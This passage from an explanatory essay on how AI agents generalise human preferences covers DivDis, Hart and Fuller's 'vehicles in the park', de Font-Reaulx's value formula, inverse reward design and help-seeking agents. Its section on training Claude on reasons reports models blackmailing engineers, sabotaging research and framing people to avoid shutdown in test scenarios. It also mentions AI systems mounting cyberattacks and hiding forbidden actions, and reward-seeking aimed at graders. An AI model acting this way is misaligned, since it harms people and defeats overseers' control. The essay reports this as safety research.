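This result is encouraging because designers often have plenty of new situations and nobody to judge them. Unlabelled levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are now in different places, but not which of them the designers wanted the agent to reach. If an agent settles on the coin without further reward information, something in its design must favour that kind of goal. Success on CoinRun shows only that this built-in preference suits CoinRun, because a designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level would have supplied exactly the same training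 rewards.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) leaves that choice to a person. Its method, DivDis, is for classifiers whose training labels fit more than one rule. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case, a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than signs of the disease. Suppose for simplicity that every training X-ray from hospital A shows a sick patient and every one from hospital B shows a healthy patient. Then "taken at hospital A" and "has diseased lungs" fit the labels equally well.

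In the first stage, DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(p_i \,\|\, p_{\text{train}})$$

The first part penalises any head *f*<sub>*i*</sub> that gets the training labels wrong. The second uses unlabelled cases from the new setting and penalises mutual information, *I*, which measures how well one head's answers predict another's. The third penalises a head if its mix of answers on the new cases, *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, differs greatly from the mix of labels in training. The constants *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> weight the last two parts.

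Suppose the new cases are 100 X-rays, half from each hospital, and half of each hospital's patients are sick. If both heads have learned to recognise the hospital, they agree on every X-ray, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one has learned the hospital and the other the disease, each of the four combinations of answers occurs 25 times, and their mutual information is zero. Training therefore pushes the heads towards different rules. Two heads that always gave opposite answers would also share 1 bit, so making one head contradict the other doesn't lower the penalty. A head that called everyone healthy would share no information with any other, which the third part of the loss is meant to prevent.

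In the second stage, a person labels a few of the new cases and the method keeps the head that fits those labels best. In this example, the heads disagree about 50 of the 100 X-rays. If one of them is always right, a correct label for any of those 50 is enough to identify it.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports that its method performed substantially better than others on datasets whose labels left the rule very unclear, though the method needs some unlabelled data and a few labels. The paper also reports that the heads learned meaningful, complementary features that nobody had specified in advance.

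The method depends heavily on the unlabelled cases. If the new X-rays also showed only sick patients at hospital A and healthy ones at hospital B, the two rules would still give the same answers, and the penalty could only push the heads towards some other, possibly useless, difference. One of the heads must also learn the intended rule. If there are two heads but a third plausible rule, such as one that depends on the patient's age, a person might have to choose between two wrong rules. The rules may also be related in reality. If one hospital does treat sicker patients, a penalty on any shared information pushes at least one head away from the truth.

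Reward-seeking is harder still for this approach. The candidate goals "please the grader" and "serve the user" lead to different behaviour when the grader makes a mistake, so a person could in principle label those cases correctly. But once developers train on these labels, guessing what the person will approve of fits them too, which is the same difficulty that Demski's bridge classifier faces. Højmark and colleagues made the two goals lead to different behaviour by changing what the model believed about the grader, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin. That let them measure reward-seeking, but training against the behaviour they found might only teach a model more about what its graders reward.

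## Extending preferences through the reasons behind them

A robot that had learned to carry parcels to red doors would stop relying on the color if it knew that the company cared about the door because the customer lives behind it. Knowing the reason for a preference can also keep a robot from being misled by a resemblance. If it knew its operator wanted the tulips to survive, it could work out that it should keep off the flower bed, even if the soil felt like turf. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether to apply a rule by resemblance or by purpose, and their examples show what each approach gets wrong.

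### No vehicles in the park

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. The *Harvard Law Review* published the lecture in 1958, with a reply by Lon Fuller.

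Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would say about a truck from the Second World War. Some local patriots want to mount it on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens, who think it's an eyesore, invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it could hardly be more like a standard vehicle. But on its pedestal it makes no noise and can't run anybody over. If the council banned vehicles to keep the park quiet and visitors safe, it has no reason to refuse the memorial.

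Fuller's other example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police reach him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger, the only one sleeping, would be unfaithful to the law. He clearly thinks not, because the lawmakers were presumably worried about people who take over the benches for the night.

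Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, adds that a judge who relied on surface features might allow helicopters in the park and ban wheelchairs. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the council wanted quiet and safety.

| Case | Judging by surface features | Judging by quiet and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving through | Forbidden | Forbidden |
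| Truck on a pedestal | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Helicopter landing | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Wheelchair | Forbidden | Allowed |

According to the same notes, Hart thought that critics exaggerated such difficulties. Most laws apply quite clearly to most cases, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow. Fuller agrees that many cases are easy, but he thinks this is because every plausible purpose leads to the same decision. For example, a noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or safety, so nobody needs to ask which.

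*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. The designers of an agent don't have to go that far. In Hart's view, as Fuller describes it, judges apply a word directly to cases in its core and consider the rule's purpose only in the penumbra. An agent could similarly copy preferences between close cases, as PATERN does within its distance limit, and reason about purposes only beyond that. But it would get both the truck and the tulips wrong, because the truck lies well inside the word's core and the tulips lay well inside PATERN's limit.

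Purposes can be ambiguous too. If the council also wanted the park to look beautiful, the citizens who call the truck an eyesore have a good argument. An agent that extends preferences through reasons therefore has to find the right reasons, and the stated rule may not include them.

### De Font-Reaulx's argument

De Font-Reaulx thinks that reasons can solve the value generalization problem. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

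1. Many of a person's values serve other values. People want one outcome because they believe it will help to bring about or prevent another.
2. People correctly predict what strangers think of outcomes those strangers have never faced, including unprecedented ones, by working out how the outcomes would affect things the strangers care about.
3. So an agent that models the links between a person's values can make these predictions too.

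To illustrate how some values serve others, de Font-Reaulx describes a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. She wants it because she doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine helps. Someone who knows this can predict that she will probably get vaccinated, and someone who only sees her get the injection can infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx also cites research in cognitive neuroscience that explains much of human motivation as the calculation of expected value.

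He illustrates predicting a stranger's attitude with Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met. He knows nothing about how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want one in his bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health and bodily integrity, which the cousin very probably values. In the same way, people can tell that others would not want a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

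An ordinary utility function doesn't contain enough information for an agent to reason like this. It can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx sees this as a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. After watching Miriam choose the vaccine, a system using this method might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would have no basis for predicting that she wants a feverish colleague to stay at home.

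He proposes storing the missing links in a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes.

### Calculating the value of a vaccination

In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r*(*o*) is its intrinsic value, meaning how much the person wants it for its own sake, and *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are the other outcomes it affects. The impact of *o* on an outcome *x* is the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it:

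$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\bigr] - \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\bigr]$$

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the ones the person believes.

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and its absence a value of 0. She believes vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. Her expected value is −10 × 0.1 = −1 with the vaccine and −10 × 0.4 = −4 without it. Vaccination is therefore worth −1 − (−4) = 3. If she dislikes needles, *r*(*o*) might be −0.5, which would reduce the total to 2.5.

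Now suppose her employer offers to install air filters, which she has never mentioned. If she believes they would cut her risk from 0.4 to 0.3, they are worth 1 to her, so she should want them, though less than the vaccine. An agent that looked for the most similar known case would probably not connect an air filter with an injection. The formula can also produce values outside the range the agent already knows. An outcome that would give flu to Miriam and to several people she loves can score far below −10, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule could never score it below the worst case she had mentioned.

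Because the formula measures the difference an outcome makes, the value of vaccination depends on Miriam's circumstances. If she already has some immunity and her risk of flu is 0.1 with or without the vaccine, vaccination is worth nothing to her. De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with the usual calculation of a state's value in reinforcement learning. That calculation counts only the remaining risk of flu, so it would give the vaccinated state a value of −1 whether or not Miriam already had some immunity.

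The probabilities also have to reflect causes, not just correlations. Suppose hospital staff are more likely than other people to get vaccinated, but also meet more infected patients. Vaccinated people might then catch flu as often as everyone else, which would make the vaccine look useless. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends replacing *o* with do(*o*), the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for a hypothetical intervention. Here it means asking what would happen if Miriam got vaccinated and kept the same job.

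Longer chains of reasons need extra care because the formula can count the same difference twice. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it would certainly cost her a week's pay, a loss she values at −10. The formula gives flu a value of −10 and the absence of flu a value of +10, which is the same difference with the sign reversed. The gap between them is now 20, so vaccination appears to be worth 6, although it reduces her expected loss by only 3. Fixing the value of not having flu at 0, as in the first calculation, removes the error.

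### Values with no further reason

The premise that values serve other values can't hold for every value. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who observed that a man may exercise to keep his health, and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. For ends like this, the formula reduces to *r*(*o*), whose size it doesn't determine. There may be many such ends. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common.

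His premise requires only that *many* values serve other values, which is enough to make the method useful. The agent still has to learn the basic values from what people do and say, but it can infer many more from each one. If the operator loves tulips for their own sake, the agent can predict what the operator thinks of footprints, slugs, hailstorms and a leaking can of weedkiller. It can't derive whether the operator also loves daffodils, so it has to ask or rely on their resemblance to tulips. Knowing the reasons behind preferences therefore lets the agent use a similarity measure less often, but it still needs one.

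People's success at predicting strangers' attitudes might have another explanation. They may infer that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion from the resemblance of scorpions to wasps and snakes, or from the fact that most people dislike scorpions. De Font-Reaulx replies that this can't explain predictions about unprecedented events, since there are no earlier cases to generalise from. The reply isn't decisive, because new catastrophes resemble old ones, at least in that people die.

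A better test is a case where resemblance and consequences lead to different predictions. A dead scorpion inside a glass paperweight looks much like a live one, but few people would expect the cousin to run from it. That prediction is hard to explain unless people consider what the scorpion could do. It doesn't show how accurate such predictions are in general, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't measure their accuracy. The live scorpion is an easy example because almost nobody wants to be stung. It would be harder to guess whether the cousin would rather have a parcel left in the rain or with a talkative neighbour, even though the reasons on both sides are familiar.

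### False beliefs and faulty causal models

People often want things because of false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who smokes because they wrongly believe it barely affects their health, and who would otherwise stop. Suppose this person gives the pleasure of smoking a value of 2 and serious illness a value of −100. They think smoking raises their chance of illness by 0.01, but the true figure is 0.2. Smoking is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 according to their beliefs, but 2 − 20 = −18 according to the true figure.

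The formula uses the person's own probabilities, so it correctly predicts that they want a cigarette. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help them get one. His approach at least makes the smoker's mistake visible, because it stores beliefs separately from basic values. An agent could see that the smoker minds illness as much as anyone and is wrong only about the risk. It could then tell them the real risk and let them decide. An agent with only a utility function that gave smoking a score of 1 couldn't tell whether there was anything to correct.

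As with Ben and the anchovies, the agent may not be able to tell which beliefs and values led to a choice. If Miriam's brother refuses the vaccine, he may not mind flu, or he may mind it very much and believe that the vaccine causes it. The agent should predict that he wants an air filter in the second case but not in the first.

The agent's own beliefs may also be wrong, especially in unfamiliar situations, where it most needs reasons. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a frozen pond, and its operator gives losing the robot a value of −100. From its experience of pavements, the robot estimates a 0.01 chance that a hard, smooth surface will give way, but the chance for this ice is 0.3. It therefore calculates an expected loss of 1 when the real figure is 30, even though it knows exactly what its operator cares about.

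If the values are correct, the error in an impact is the gap between *V*(*x*) and *V*(¬*x*) multiplied by the error in how much *o* changes the probability of *x*. A small error about probability can therefore cause a large error in the impact when that gap is large.

A reasonable reply is that the strength of ice is the same for every operator, so designers can learn about it from physics, measurements or other robots without asking anybody about their preferences. Only the operator can supply the −100. So reasons turn part of a question about values into a question about facts, which is often easier to answer. They help much less with a technology whose effects nobody yet understands, because neither the agent nor the person has a reliable causal model of it.

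### Reasons that diverge in extreme cases

Even an agent with an accurate causal model may be unable to tell which reason is behind a preference, because several reasons can support it equally well. For example, the council would ban a noisy car whether it wanted to keep the park quiet or to keep people safe. The two reasons would lead to different decisions about a silent electric car, which leaves the park quiet but can still hit someone.

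Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) argues that such differences become larger in extreme cases. It starts from the observation that people with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. If the two traits follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, the strongest arm in a group of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. That person's grip should be about 2.9 standard deviations above average, and roughly two people in the group will have a stronger grip.

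Alexander finds the same pattern in surveys of happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come first. Latin American countries come first for how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries for how meaningful people find their lives. Australia has comparatively low rates of depression. By all of these measures, a millionaire with a loving family would be happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learned the word "happy" from examples like these could come to associate it mainly with satisfaction or mainly with positive emotion, and the examples would not show which.

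In one of Alexander's illustrations, two people have learned slightly different concepts of happiness. The first scores Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the second scores Finland at 4.5 and Costa Rica at 5. They agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean different things.

Alexander thinks that moral systems diverge much more sharply. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules mostly agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but their principles lead to entirely different futures when taken to extremes. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, whereas a religious believer would consider a utilitarian's ideal universe, filled with brain tissue experiencing euphoria, an abomination. Alexander therefore compares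 moral systems to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines instead. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them on that stretch. Beyond it, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

This is a problem for de Font-Reaulx's proposal because an agent learns people's reasons from their ordinary preferences. A reason that predicts all of those preferences correctly may still be the wrong one for an unprecedented outcome, which is where he expects reasons to be most useful. The objection doesn't affect his catastrophe example, since nearly every reason anyone might have counts against a disaster that kills a great many people. The problem arises with outcomes that serve some of a person's reasons extremely well and violate others.

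An agent could respond by choosing only options that all the plausible reasons support. One commenter on the essay similarly advises people to stick to things that at least a few moral systems agree are good. Another replies that this works well for anyone who lacks the power to do otherwise, but is less helpful when thinking about a being that could reshape the world. The delivery robot lacks that power, and it can usually take a route that is both quiet and safe. A very powerful agent might be unable to bring about any future that satisfies every reason.

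Finding out which reason the person holds may not be enough either. Alexander says that his own moral intuitions favor following all the lines at once, so once they separate, every destination seems repugnant to him. In that case there is no hidden preference to infer. He adds that this is a problem for people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it, and that anyone who believes in objective moral facts can aim for those.

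### Training language models on reasons

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether learning reasons helps an agent in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends for them (*Claude's Constitution*). In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that thoroughly explaining the reasons behind these intentions makes training more likely to produce good values.

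Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this idea on a known fault in older models. In fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did seriously unethical things to achieve its assigned goal or avoid shutdown. The main tests, called honeypots, gave it opportunities to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took these opportunities 22% of the time on average.

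The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by temporarily giving the assistant extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for human decisions. The assistant still declined, but it more often explained its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

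They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant doesn't have to act or resist temptation itself, so these conversations are much less like the test. The table gives the results and the amount of training data in tokens (short pieces of text).

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
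| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Declining with ethical reasons, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the result of training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best in the overall misbehaviour category of a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved scores on the tests but not on the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because developers lose a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone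 in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The comparison between 15% and 3% is good evidence that the explanations mattered, because the assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of examples. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instructions may have changed other things about the responses, such as how cautious they were. The advice data have the same problem. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better as the last step in preparing the data, and without this step the rate was 19% instead of 1%. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

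The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories targeted the situations in the tests. With a large, carefully built set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The stories may not have worked by teaching reasons, though. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when Claude encounters a situation its safety training didn't cover, it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as a fictional AI would in such a story. Stories about admirable AI systems would then give it better characters to imitate, which is closer to generalising by resemblance. The researchers included the characters' thoughts and motives in the stories, but don't know which features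 are necessary. They also found that adding unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training made the models improve faster on the tests, so reasons were not the only thing that helped.

These studies support de Font-Reaulx's general idea more than his particular method. The models learned from text that contained reasons, but nobody showed that they represented one value as a means to another or that they estimated the impact of an outcome. The tests also measured whether a model would avoid actions that almost everyone considers wrong, not whether it could work out what a particular person would want, as in the case of Miriam and the air filters.

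### Whether this training generalises well

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside language models, says that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that developers increasingly need to investigate why.

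This conflicts less with the earlier results than it may seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey says that it often doesn't. Their experiments also include examples of training that didn't fully carry over. Training on test-like dilemmas had little effect beyond the tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what they themselves believed.

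Training on specific failures can sometimes bring broader improvements, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained for, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method had to succeed on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged narrow solutions, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But an improvement carries over more easily from one test of deception to another than from giving advice to resisting blackmail.

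There is more disagreement about the models Anthropic has released. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods contributed to a "far safer model" in Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in their tests of fictional dilemmas. The incidents Lindsey mentions show that improvements on such tests did not prevent serious misbehaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered only certain scenarios and could not rule out harmful behaviour in others. Both accounts are consistent with the idea that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples alone, but not well enough to rely on in untested situations.

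## Recognising unfamiliar situations and asking people

When an agent reaches an unfamiliar case and can't rely on copied preferences or the reasons behind them, it can act cautiously, ask somebody, or follow new instructions that cover the case. At the pebble path, a cautious robot would keep to the grass, which it knows. A robot that asks would send its operator a photograph and wait for a reply. A robot that follows new instructions would take the pebbles if its operator had told it that morning that they are better than grass.

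### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. When the robot comes to lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into the lava.

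The robot's mistake is to treat Alice's reward function as a complete account of what she wants. Inverse reward design treats it as evidence. Alice chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the places she had in mind, so it is good evidence about dirt and grass and no evidence about lava. The robot considers many candidate reward functions and gives each the probability

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

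Here *w* lists the reward that a candidate function gives to each feature, such as a square of grass, and *w̃* is the list Alice wrote. *M̃* is the environment she had in mind, and *φ̃* counts how much of each feature the robot meets there when it follows *w̃*. The number *β* represents how good Alice is at designing rewards, and *P*(*w*) is the robot's belief before it saw her reward. Dividing by *Z̃*(*w*) stops the robot from favouring candidates that give every behaviour a high score.

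Suppose that in Alice's environment the robot crosses eight squares of dirt, two of grass and none of lava. A candidate's score *w* · *φ̃* is then eight times its reward for dirt plus two times its reward for grass. Changing its reward for lava changes neither the score nor *Z̃*(*w*), so after seeing Alice's reward, the robot is as unsure about lava as it was before.

This uncertainty is useful only if the robot's planner takes it into account. Suppose the robot thinks lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 a square, all equally likely, and every step costs 1. A direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward scores the direct route at −6 and the detour at −10, and takes the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead:

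$$\xi^* = \underset{\xi}{\arg\max}\; \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

where *ξ* is a path, *φ*(*ξ*) counts its features, and the minimum runs over a sample of plausible reward functions. In the worst case the direct route scores −26, so the robot takes the detour.

The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. A robot using inverse reward design touched lava substantially less often than one that took the reward literally.

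In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every training square. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's reward function relied on one sensor, but a reward function that relied on the other would have fitted the training map equally well. The cautious robot therefore went to the target on which both sensors agreed. PATERN also uses disagreement to test for new terrain, but between two predictions of utility.

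In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked when Alice's reward was a linear function of those measurements. It worked less well when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target squares labelled the squares first. The classifier had to label lava as one of those three types, which hid most of the evidence that the square was new.

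### The cost of caution

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises along with bad ones. If the unfamiliar squares contained gold instead of lava, the calculation above would be the same, and the robot would still go around them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold". *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the plausible reward functions, which also counts against actions that might turn out very well.

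For the delivery robot, this means crossing the lawn every day to avoid a pebble path the operator would have been happy for it to use. Like PATERN when it underrates a surface, the robot never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

A cautious planner also needs a safe default to compare each path with, because rewards are relative. If the default is staying where it is, the robot tends to stay put whenever it is very unsure, which is sensible on a pavement but dangerous halfway across a road. If the default is typical behaviour in training, the robot looks for a route like the ones it knows. The second choice did best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps usually contained such a route. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

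The method also works only if the robot's list of candidates includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of these values is likely to capture what Alice wants, so all the candidates the robot is considering would be wrong. They expect the method to be most useful for identifying questions to ask the designer.

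### When to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that, at each of *T* steps, either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm), and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the chances at each step. Small risks therefore compound. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

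The agent can't learn by trial and error, because any untried action could be catastrophic. It also never observes an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. To apply an answer to other cases, it needs the local generalisation assumption described earlier, that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. The Lipschitz condition implies this if the mentor always takes the best action.

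The agent then follows a simple procedure:

1. A policy learned from the mentor's answers proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that case is within a threshold distance *ε*, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the new case.

It also asks at random from time to time to improve the learned policy.

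Suppose the mentor has told the delivery robot to cross concrete and grass but to go around loose rock, and the threshold is 0.5. The pebbles are 0.4 from concrete and 2.1 from rock. If the policy proposes crossing, the robot crosses, because the mentor chose that action in a case only 0.4 away. If the policy proposes going around, the robot asks, because the mentor chose that action only for rock, which is over the threshold. Concrete is within the threshold, but the mentor's choice to cross it is no evidence that going around the pebbles is safe.

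This check limits the cost of a mistake. Suppose the agent acts without asking in situation *s*, and the mentor would have done something else. The agent must have a stored case *s′*, at most *ε* away, in which the mentor chose the action it took. If *π* is the mentor's policy and *μ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then

$$\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s')) \;\le\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \;\le\; L\varepsilon$$

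With *L* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.5, a mistake can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points. The total extra risk is at most this amount times the number of mistakes, and the learned policy keeps that number low. A smaller threshold reduces the risk each mistake can add, but the agent then has to ask about more cases before every new case is close to a stored one.

### Mentors nobody can learn from

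The procedure doesn't work for every mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor can follow any policy, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of its steps becomes almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe as *T* grows. This holds even if the mentor never causes one, and even if the agent knows *L* and every situation it will face.

Their proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the most risk in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and *L* = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake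 has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

The agent can do well only if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might cross any surface below a certain level of bumpiness. A few answers near that level are then enough to predict most of the others. Learning theorists measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the policies in a class can produce every combination of yes and no. The VC dimension of the bumpiness rule is 1, since no such mentor would cross the bumpier of two surfaces and avoid the smoother one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

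A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't cluster too heavily in a few places. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the bumpiness rule doesn't meet. In both cases, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as *T* grows.

### Environments with no second chance

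A delivery robot could avoid catastrophe by never leaving the depot, but it would make no deliveries. Plaut and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that must both avoid catastrophe and earn reward. Its actions affect what happens next, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the environment.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has two buttons, one leading to Heaven forever and the other to Hell. Without help, the agent can't know which is which. Under some earlier theories, an agent that chose Hell would still count as doing well, because its later actions are compared only with the best ones available in Hell, where all actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards.

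They prove that the gap in total reward and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than *T*, so the average gap per step approaches zero and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The proof uses the same procedure and the same restrictions on the mentor's policy. Local generalisation must now apply to consequences, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to similar probabilities for what happens next. The agent must observe its situation completely and measure distances to its stored cases perfectly, but doesn't need to see rewards.

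The number of questions grows roughly like *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a billion steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 5.6 million (0.6%) |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 32 million (3.2%) |
| 8 | 464,000 (46%) | 316 million (32%) |

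At one decision a second, the delivery robot would take a million steps in less than twelve days. In PATERN's eight-dimensional representation space, it would ask a question about every two seconds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that in many dimensions the number of questions grows only barely slower than *T*. They suggest that an agent that started with existing data, instead of learning everything from its mentor, could need far fewer questions.

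The requirement that the agent measure distances perfectly may be harder to relax. Plaut and colleagues compare it to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases, which nobody has built. If the delivery robot relied on a rough sense of distance, it would consider the tulip bed familiar and cross it without asking. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless too.

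Even without such a guarantee, engineers can measure how well an agent chooses its questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with obstacles that a simulated human colleague can resolve, but only if the agent asks about the right thing. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of obstacles the agent asks about). On a task with four obstacles, an agent that asks fifty questions to find them all scores 0.15, while an agent that asks one relevant question and then guesses scores 0.40.

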